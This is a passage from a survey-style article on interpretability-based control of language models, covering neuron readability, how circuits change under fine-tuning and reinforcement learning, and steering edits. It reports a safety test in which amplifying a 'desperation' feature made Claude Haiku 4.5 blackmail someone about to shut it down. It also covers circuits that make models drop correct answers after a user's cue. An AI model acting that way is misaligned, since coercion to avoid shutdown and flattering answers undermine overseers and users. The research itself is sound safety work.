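The scores support this conclusion for Gemma but less clearly for Llama, whose top head stands out from the second more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The projection could also miss a signal that accounts for little of the variation in the stream, so the Qwen models may have computed part of the answer before those heads acted. The families may therefore differ less than the paper suggests. The paper also labels only the Llama and Gemma models as instruction-trained, so family may not be the only difference between the models.

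Six models were almost equally accurate, and patching at the first digit of either number changed the output in all of them, but they did not all process those digits in the same part of the network. An engineer could reasonably use a circuit from a small Qwen model to guide a search in a larger Qwen model. A search in Llama or Gemma would have to consider a wider range of layers and heads.

The Llama result is also relevant to Venkatesh's argument, because Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention. If its number comparison really is distributed, grouped-query attention alone is not enough to concentrate a behaviour in one or two heads. However, the two studies measured concentration differently and on different tasks.

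### Whether neurons stay readable in very large models

If engineers have to find circuits again in each model, they need units that they can interpret with little extra work. Learned features require training a second network for every new model. MLP neurons are already part of the model, but many researchers avoided them because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

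Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the best-known examples of superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

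Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job. The essay reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured three things in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which appeared in November. Tigges also led the Pythia study. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, which is large but far from the trillions in Cammarata's claim.

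- **Sparsity:** they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the model's expert neurons at each step. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.
- **Detection:** AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
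- **Simulation:** predicting a neuron's strong activity from its description recovered 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired after ablation.

Random text makes the detection test fairly easy, because a description may only need to get the topic right. The simulation test is closer to what control requires, since it measures effects on the model, but it covers only strong activity.

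*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But a neuron can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling it to suppress hacking advice might also make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible.

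Facts were also spread over many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so researchers could interpret them, but researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search.

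The main objection about size comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the other three families of standard (not mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

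The whole computation could therefore become harder to follow even as each neuron became easier to describe. This may matter less for control than it appears from the numbers, because keeping the loss almost unchanged requires nearly everything the model does on a token, whereas an engineer may need only the part that produces one behaviour. That part is still hard to find, because the neurons that matter on one prompt may not matter on the next, as Li and Subramani found in much smaller models.

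inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse under a broader count. Goodfire had left one expert untouched because it processes every token. Including that expert raised the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% when the study ranked all the neurons together.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection by asking which documents Goodfire's results rest on. It suggests trying jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron description that works on ordinary web text may fail on the inputs that a safeguard has to handle. The post also suggests a useful test, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

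Other researchers rejected the broader optimism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Even if neurons are readable, other parts of the model may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack concepts together in the residual stream rather than in the neurons, because the need for compression is much greater there. Neuron descriptions also leave out the attention heads, which perform most of the known steps in IOI and in retrieving text from long documents. An engineer looking for a refusal circuit in a larger assistant might be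 able to tell which neurons respond to a harmful request, but would still have to trace how attention carries that information to the tokens where the model generates its answer.

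## Keeping the circuit valid after further training

An engineer who has located a refusal circuit in a deployed assistant may need it to keep working after developers update the model's weights.

The same problem arises when researchers use a circuit to decide which weights to train. In this approach, called locate-then-update, they find the parts of the model that matter for a task and freeze the rest during training. The aim is to change one behaviour without disturbing others. The approach assumes that the parts that matter before training are also the ones that need to change.

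### Tracking circuits through fine-tuning

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Their 15 datasets included IOI, Greater-Than, arithmetic, sentiment and factual questions. In most experiments, the model had to learn one target task while keeping its performance on another, usually school science questions. They trained for ten passes through the data and examined the circuits at 20 points in each pass.

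Their first measure, circuit distance, shows how much the importance of each edge has changed:

> circuit distance = sum over all edges of |I before training − I after training|

Here, I is the effect on the model's output of patching that edge. The team scales the result so that tasks with larger effects don't automatically get larger distances.

The second measure, circuit stability, shows whether different samples of the same task give the same circuit:

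> circuit stability = average of ρ(edge ranking from sample 1, edge ranking from sample 2)

Each sample is a random 20% of the task's data, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The third measure, circuit conflict, estimates how much two tasks compete for the same parts of the model. It represents each task's circuit as logical statements about which parts the circuit needs together and which can substitute for each other. A solver then finds the smallest set of statements from the two tasks that cannot all be true at once. A larger set means greater conflict.

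The table shows the distance (in units of 10⁻⁵) and stability for five tasks in Mistral 7B.

| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
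| Matching a pronoun to a name, already mastered | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Attention usually changed more than the MLP blocks, except on the pronoun task. Chen and colleagues associate attention with skills, such as continuing a pattern, and MLP blocks with stored knowledge.

Circuits also changed on tasks the model had already mastered. The team fine-tuned the model on 500 examples from each of three tasks, all of which it already answered correctly. The attention distance was 0.80–1.06, compared with 1.35–1.89 for three tasks the model did badly. Accuracy on the mastered examples fell by 3–7 percentage points, so the model had not just found a new way to do equally well.

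The distance can be large even when the behaviour stays in the same components. Suppose two edges have effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and training doubles both. The unscaled distance is 0.8, although the edges' relative effects are unchanged. The distance also starts at zero because the team compares the first circuit with itself. It therefore leaves out the differences from repeating a search on an unchanged model, which were large for the copying circuits in Pythia.

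### Training only the weights in the circuit

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on arithmetic by training either all the weights, only the 800 weight matrices in the original circuit, or 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. Both restricted methods beat full training, but the circuit did no better than the random matrices. Across circuit sizes from 500 to 4,000 matrices, arithmetic accuracy was 71–76% with the circuit and 72–75% with random matrices. The researchers suggest that training fewer weights makes it easier to balance the two tasks, regardless of which weights are trained.

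They report that the circuit did gain an advantage at 3,000 to 3,500 matrices. But this is nearly 80% of the available matrices, so at that point the method is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

These results seem to conflict with earlier successes in knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model, and unlearning, which makes a model forget something. The team's explanation is that MLP circuits change little during training, so an old circuit is still a reasonable guide to knowledge but not to skills.

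The experiment made the model forget either hazardous biology or how to complete repeated sequences. The error rate on the biology questions reached 73.6% with circuit-chosen weights and 71.6% with random ones, compared with 95.5% and 95.2% for repeated sequences. The difference is in the predicted direction, but a gain of 2 points on one dataset is weak evidence that circuits are a good guide even for knowledge. Engineers should still be wary of assuming that a method that works for editing facts will also work for changing skills.

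A circuit found after fine-tuning did help. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, then went back to the original model and trained only the weights in that circuit. On arithmetic, accuracy improved substantially on both the target task and the task they wanted to preserve.

### Using the change in a circuit to guide training

Wang, Hu and colleagues had already reported in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) that circuits could improve fine-tuning. They studied tasks that models did badly before fine-tuning, such as adding and subtracting, extending number sequences and finding least common multiples. They mostly used Pythia 1.4B, with a smaller comparison across GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B.

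The team used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the edges at successive checkpoints. Faithfulness stayed above 70% throughout, even before training, when the model usually gave wrong answers. They measured change as:

> change rate = average number of nodes (or edges) that changed between checkpoints / number in the initial circuit

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the new nodes were in the middle and later layers, while edges changed most in the middle layers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reconnect existing components more than it adds new ones. Part of the difference in rates comes from the method, though, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. The circuits also changed less as training continued.

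Wang and colleagues used these changes to improve LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them. The rank of an addition sets how complex a change it can make. Their version, CircuitLoRA, works as follows:

1. Find the task's circuit before and after fine-tuning.
2. Add up the edge changes in each layer and select the five layers that changed most.
3. Start again from the original model, with rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere.

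| Task | Ordinary LoRA, rank 16 | CircuitLoRA | Five random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 78.4% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 83.4% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 91.2% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 97.3% | 99.4% | 97.7% |

CircuitLoRA trained fewer weights than ordinary LoRA (0.72% of the model against 0.88%). Across these five tasks and four other ranges of addition and subtraction, it was on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary LoRA and 4.0 points more accurate than the version with random layers. The selected layers also usually had a higher learning rate, which may explain part of the gain over ordinary LoRA.

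The team also tried to predict which layers would matter for a combined task, such as "(61 − 45) × 45 =". They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division. Of the 100 highest-scoring edges in this union, 69 were also in the top 100 for the combined task. The two original circuits had only 51 in common.

The model reached 65.5% on the combined task when the team used the union to choose the five layers, compared with 67.2% using the combined task's own circuit and 62.3% using random layers. The union therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain over random layers that the task's own circuit gave. But choosing five layers requires much less precision than explaining the computation, and the team did not test whether the union could do the combined task with the rest of the model ablated.

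### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Both studies find that circuits change during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues failed to guide fine-tuning with a circuit from before training, whereas CircuitLoRA needs one from afterwards. The experiment with the later circuit makes this difference in timing the most likely explanation for the studies' apparent disagreement about whether circuits can guide fine-tuning. However, CircuitLoRA also keeps training every layer, and the studies used different models and tasks, so these differences could also explain it.

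The drawback is having to fine-tune the model once to learn how to fine-tune it better. Since circuits change less as training goes on, a short trial run might be enough to choose the weights, but neither team tested this.

More recently, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, searched Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B for rows of MLP weights whose removal corrected wrong answers, then trained only those rows. Training about 1.5% of the rows raised Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% for LoRA. Llama's accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, while LoRA reduced it to 50%.

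The researchers also repaired five kinds of error in sequence, searching for a new circuit in the updated model each time. No earlier repair lost more than 8 percentage points. This is encouraging for models that developers update repeatedly, but the experiment tested newly found circuits rather than old ones. Liu and colleagues also only ablated their random circuits and did not train the random rows, so the result does not settle whether locating the rows was necessary.

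### What reinforcement learning changes

Much less is known about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good outputs instead of giving it answers to copy. The best evidence on a specific circuit comes from *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), a study of why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the activity they had without the cue reversed 69–92% of these changes, while resetting random sets of heads reversed at most 8%.

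The heads already existed in the pretrained models. The researchers compared checkpoints from just before and after the reinforcement learning stage in two families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, and found that the cue had a stronger effect afterwards in 12 of 13 tests. When they swapped the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers, each checkpoint moved 61–73% of the way towards the other's sensitivity to suggested answers. These causal tests used only one pair of 7- to 8-billion-parameter models per family.

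An intervention designed before this stage might therefore still target useful heads but be too weak afterwards. Checking only the original heads could also miss the change, because the swapped layers were below the heads that read the cue.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, also found that important heads survived training. They studied whether a model follows a passage that contradicts a fact it has memorised. They trained separate copies of one model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO (which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt). In each copy they examined, at least seven of the top eight heads were the same as before training. However, GRPO hardly changed the behaviour, so it was a weak test of whether the heads would survive.

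The same study includes a rare test of an old intervention on a newly trained model. Before DPO training, the researchers found a direction for following the passage, and they later subtracted it from the DPO model. The model then gave the passage's answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. But 41% of its outputs did not clearly follow either source, up from 27%.

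Circuits for harder reasoning may be less durable. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) searched for circuits every 100 training steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning added many attention heads to the circuit, and most remained until the end of training. GRPO added fewer heads, and they entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Some of this turnover could be noise in the search.

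Further training can also make a circuit more or less concentrated. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared edge scores before and after training in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. Reinforcement learning generally strengthened the edges and spread importance across more of them, while the one DPO model changed less consistently. By contrast, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits found afterwards. A circuit may therefore change size even if its main heads survive.

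### Deciding when to search again

Searching for the circuit again after every update would be safest, but testing the old one first takes much less compute. Before the update, the engineer should record the circuit's faithfulness, how much of the behaviour remains without it, and the intervention's effects on the target behaviour and on other tasks. Repeating the search on new prompts shows how much these figures normally vary. The engineer can then run the same tests on the updated model.

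- If the results stay within the normal range, keep the circuit and the intervention.
- If the circuit is still faithful but the intervention has become weaker or stronger, adjust its strength and check the side effects again.
- If faithfulness has fallen by more than the normal variation, search again.
- If more of the behaviour now survives when the old circuit is disabled, look for a new route, even if the old circuit is still faithful.

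Some updates, such as training directly on refusals, justify a new search for the circuit straight away. A circuit made mostly of attention heads also needs closer checking, as does any circuit after training on many tasks at once. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attention distance for completing repeated sequences was 1.43 when the model had no other task to preserve and 1.85 when it had ten.

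An engineer who wants to use the circuit to choose which weights to train should find the circuit again after a trial run, then restart from the original model and train only the weights in the new circuit. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in a separate run will show whether using the circuit made any difference.

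## Intervening on a located circuit

An engineer who has found a refusal circuit still has to decide how to change it. Disabling a head, adding a direction to its output and retraining its weights may have very different effects. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, treats locating a behaviour as diagnosis and steering it as a separate stage. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that any particular intervention will work.

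### From a location to an edit

A careful intervention study usually goes through five steps.

1. Choose the site, meaning the components to change and the tokens at which to change them.
2. Derive the edit, such as a direction to add or subtract.
3. Set the strength on one set of cases.
4. Fix all of these choices and test them on new cases.
5. Run controls: a random direction of the same size, the same kind of edit at other sites, and cases or tasks where nothing should change.

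Random controls are important because any disturbance can change a model's answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to look for security flaws in code. Suppressing a direction associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, but suppressing each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. Much of the apparent effect therefore did not depend on the direction they had found.

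### Is the best-located layer the best one to edit?

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that locates facts. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer completes "is in the city of" with "Seattle". Restoring the original activity in a few neighbouring layers then shows how much of the right answer's probability P comes back:

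> tracing effect = (P after restoring − P with noise) / (P originally − P with noise)

The ROME method rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP block, whose layer was chosen using average tracing results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing also predicts where to edit an individual fact. They tried to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had learned, making the edit at several different layers.

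At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing added so little partly because ROME's high success rate left little variation to predict. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial problem that closely resembled it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt.

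Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, so an edit to one layer can override information from others. Tracing may correctly show where a fact travels when the model runs normally without showing the best place to insert a new one. Their experiments covered short factual prompts in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for other behaviours.

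Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness. They selected the 16 of Alpaca 7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple direction at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect.

This stopped looking like good evidence for the location when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 worked equally well when edited alone, and none of those 5 was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

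A comparison with random sites is therefore fair only if those sites also receive a well-optimised edit. This result is partly good news for control, because an engineer may have many usable sites, but it weakens the case for locating a behaviour before training an edit. The selected heads kept a small advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the model's probabilities for fixed answers instead of the text it wrote, so a test on fixed answers can favour a site that is no better for controlling what the model writes.

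Trying a weak version of an edit may be more informative than measuring location more precisely. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that location added little to predictions of which interventions would work, and that the response to a weak edit was the best predictor of the response to stronger ones. Predictions scored 0.80–0.83 in three models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

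### Following one wrong sign through a model

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether locating a circuit makes it possible to control a model's behaviour. The study used mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculates correctly. The tasks were finding the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix and integrating by parts, both of which require careful tracking of signs.

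The team collected 3,253 cases from five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, including correct solutions for comparison. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and the edit, and kept the other 2,253 for testing. Before scoring the test cases, they recorded 29 predictions, 23 of which met the standard they had set.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B had to add four terms to find a determinant:

> correct sum: 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83
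>
> Qwen's sum: 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

The third term was −4 multiplied by 30, and the rule for determinants puts a plus sign in front of it. Qwen wrote a minus sign, which turned −120 into +120. Every other step was right.

To find where the model chose the minus, the team replayed its solution up to the token before the sign. At each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate:

> lead = logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

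Minus led the correct sign by 4.8 logits before the first layer ran, because the preceding token was a closing bracket, whose embedding favours a minus next regardless of the problem. The correct sign led in the middle layers, and minus regained a lasting lead only in about the last 5% of the network. Since minus had its largest lead at the start, a researcher who looked only for the peak would have put the decision in the wrong place.

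In each of the ten combinations of model and task, 70–100% of the errors with a clear final preference peaked in the last quarter of the network. The team also observed a sixth model, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large, without intervening on it, and 39 of its 51 errors peaked late.

### One edit in five models

The edit removes the part of a layer's output that favours minus over plus. The team took the model's output weights for the two signs, subtracted one set from the other, adjusted the result for the model's final rescaling and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction d. If h is the output of a layer's MLP block, the edit is:

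> new output = h − α (h · d) d

With α = 1, the edit removes the output's component along d. With α = 3, it reverses that component and doubles its size. The team applied the edit to two late layers at once, and only at the token before the sign.

In Llama 3.3 70B, this changed 13 of 14 held-out integration errors where the model had written a minus. A random direction of matched size changed 1 of 923 errors across all models and tasks. The table shows the results at α = 3 for every case the team steered, including those from the first set.

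| Model and task | Minus changed in faulty solutions | Minus changed in correct solutions | Plus changed in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, determinants | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Gemma 3 27B, integration | 33 of 61 | 64 of 175 | 0 of 25 |
| Mistral Small 24B, determinants | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Mistral Small 24B, integration | 69 of 91 | 86 of 114 | 79 of 85 |
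| Phi-4 14B, determinants | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |
| Phi-4 14B, integration | 4 of 108 | 0 of 130 | 0 of 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, determinants | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, integration | 21 of 26 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, determinants | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, integration | 13 of 35 | 0 of 50 | No cases |

In Llama, the edit removed nearly all of the correct minus signs along with the wrong ones, as the third column shows, because the direction represents minus rather than error. In Mistral, it also changed most of the correct plus signs. Using the edit safely would require knowing in advance which signs were wrong, the same problem that made the repair in GPT-2 medium impractical.

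A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If an engineer applied the edit at every minus sign, it would help overall only if enough of those signs were wrong:

> break-even share of wrong signs = harm rate / (repair rate + harm rate)

For Gemma on determinants, the repair rate is 39% (33/84) and the harm rate is 59% (74/126). At least 60% of the minus signs would have to be wrong for the edit to help overall. Gemma answered 88% of the determinant problems correctly, so the edit would do far more harm than good.

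Qwen's integration results are the most encouraging, since the intervention changed 13 errors and damaged none of 50 correct solutions. The direction may still not distinguish right from wrong, because the correct minus signs could have had larger leads over the alternatives.

Two of the team's choices also affect how far to trust the table. They excluded errors whose lead peaked in the first few layers, which removed 48 of Qwen's 73 held-out determinant errors with a minus, including the one traced above. They also chose one of Gemma's two layers after seeing held-out results, so Gemma's figures are not a fully independent test.

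### Stamps, amplifiers and rescue layers

Layers can contribute to the same wrong sign in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues call a layer a stamp if it pushes towards minus whichever sign the model goes on to write, and an amplifier if it pushes towards whichever sign the model already favours. They distinguished the two by comparing each layer's contribution on solutions where the model wrote plus with its contribution on those where the model wrote minus.

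When Qwen wrongly wrote plus in a determinant, its layer 75 still added an average of 0.72 logits towards minus. In the same situation, Llama's layer 79 added 2.99 logits towards plus, reinforcing the error. Qwen's layer 77 pushes hardest towards plus when the model writes plus. Qwen's wrong minus signs seem to occur when layer 77 doesn't sufficiently counteract the layers that push towards minus.

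Post-training can change these roles. The researchers compared Qwen with its base model, the version before instruction training, on about 50 short arithmetic texts. Layer 78 was already a stamp in the base model, and instruction training strengthened it. Layer 75 became a stamp only after instruction training. An engineer who chose targets in the base model might have missed a layer that matters in the assistant.

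Agarwal and colleagues argue that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their results don't support this as a general rule, because Llama has the clearest amplifier, yet the edit changed a larger share of its integration errors than of any other model's. The distinction was more useful for predicting side effects. When the model had wrongly written plus in a determinant, the edit changed the sign in 29 of 68 cases in Llama but in none of 104 in Qwen.

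### Why Phi-4 resisted

Judged by depth, Phi-4 had the best-located errors of the five models, with 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors peaking late. But the edit changed only 10 of the 281 minus signs in its faulty solutions.

On determinants, the edit reduced the wrong sign's lead over the correct one by an average of 8.8 logits in Phi-4, more than in any other model. But in the first set of cases, Phi-4's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5–7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The edit cut Phi-4's lead roughly in half, which was rarely enough to change the sign.

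Phi-4 also spreads the computation over about 15 layers. The two layers that the team edited supplied only 19% of the MLP blocks' total push towards the wrong sign on determinants. Editing one layer at four times the usual maximum strength changed 12 of 57 determinant errors. Tailoring the strength to each case, based on that case's measured response, changed 5 of 10.

The title's claim that localisation does not imply steerability therefore depends partly on what counts as localisation. Phi-4's decision was well located in depth but not confined to a few components, as the team's map of layer contributions showed. Measuring how many layers contributed to the decision would have given some warning, but would not have revealed the size of the lead.

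Redundancy means that several layers do the same work, so no single layer is essential. Self-repair is the stronger claim that the remaining components change what they do after an ablation and make up for the loss, as the Backup Name Movers do in the IOI circuit.

Simple redundancy could explain most of the ablation results that Agarwal and colleagues interpret as self-repair. On Llama's integration errors, removing the minus direction from each of the two most important layers separately reduced the lead by 3.5 and 2.6 logits. Removing it from five layers together reduced the lead by 7.1, which is about what simple addition of the layers' effects would predict. Phi-4 is a better candidate for self-repair, because ablating all 15 contributing layers on determinants reduced the lead by only 1.3 logits. However, the team replaced each layer's output with an average, which may itself have favoured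 minus. The evidence would be stronger if it showed other components contributing more to minus after the ablation.

Editing more of the contributing layers should work against simple redundancy, but with self-repair the engineer also has to find components that contribute little until something else fails.

### What replaying a solution leaves out

These experiments scored only the next sign after replaying text the model had already written. The comparison is clean because everything before the sign stays the same, but it does not show whether the model would go on to reach the right answer.

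In a small number of cases, the team let the models continue writing, and the results agreed with the replays. But full solutions ran to about 1,000–1,500 tokens, and when the edit was strong they often ended without a final answer that a program could read, so the team couldn't score them at scale. The team also knew where each error was. A deployed assistant would have to detect the relevant token while writing, or apply the edit throughout and risk changing all the other minus signs.

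### Using a feature's connections to predict its effect

A component's connections may be a better guide to what it can control than its location. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported a preliminary study of features that look alike but have different effects.

When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two features related to "green" became active. Both responded to similar text and directly raised the scores of similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

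The features' strongest connections to later features explained the difference. The effective feature connected to others for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The ineffective one connected mostly to features for hex codes, the numbers that specify colours on web pages. As this suggested, when the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature did change the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

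The team then built ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. The score was:

> normalised rank = (rank of the effective feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means that Opus always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

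| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most strongly | 0.457 |
| Activating text and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and the connections improved on them. This is direct evidence that knowing part of a circuit helps in choosing an intervention. But ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is far from perfect. An engineer would still have to test the candidates, but could use the connections to decide which to try first.

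The researchers also applied the method to a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5 in which an assistant learns that someone is about to shut it down and finds compromising information about that person. Haiku normally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to use the information. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than describing it. Amplifying that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others did not.

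### A behaviour with no compact site

Sometimes a search finds nothing precise enough to edit. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told the DeepSeek model that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On 48 of 398 questions, the model switched from the right answer to the professor's. A second model, QwQ-32B, was also more easily swayed by this cue than by the other cues they tried.

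The team ran seven patching tests, copying activity from runs without the cue into runs with it. For each patch, they measured how much of the model's original preference for the right answer returned:

> restoration = (margin after patching − margin with the cue) / (margin without the cue − margin with the cue)

The margin is the right answer's logit minus the suggested answer's. Patching a useful site should restore more of this margin on questions where the model had switched to the suggested answer than on matched questions where it hadn't. One scan across layers and tokens seemed to find such sites, but patching the selected sites together on held-out questions showed no such advantage.

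A compact site may still exist. The comparison with the matched questions is hard to interpret because the team limited every score to between 0 and 1, and the amount of preference to restore varied between questions. The scan also covered only six layers and the last 24 tokens before the answer, and by then the model's written reasoning might already have favoured the professor's choice.

Gupta and colleagues had more success with a similar behaviour. They reversed most of the changed answers by resetting eight attention heads. The models and cues differed, but the contrast suggests that searching individual heads might work where patching whole layers fails.

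### What to measure before calling it control

An engineer testing an edit meant to make an assistant refuse harmful requests should measure its effect on complete answers, with the edit running as it would in deployment. The results should include:

- the share of harmful requests for which the edit changes compliance into refusal, since a large average shift in logits can leave nearly every answer unchanged, as in Phi-4
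- the size of the model's original preference for complying, especially on the requests where the edit fails
- the share of harmless requests that the assistant now refuses
- performance on unrelated tasks
- the same results for random directions and for equally well-optimised edits at random sites

These figures are imprecise because they come from few cases. With 13 successes in 14 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 66% to nearly 100%. With no harm in 72 cases, the true harm rate could be as high as 5%. Both estimates assume that the test cases resemble what users will send.

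Even an edit that does well on all of these measures may not be worth using if prompting or fine-tuning works as well. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares editing located layers with ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections and reports mixed results.

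## Choosing between circuit-based control and simpler methods

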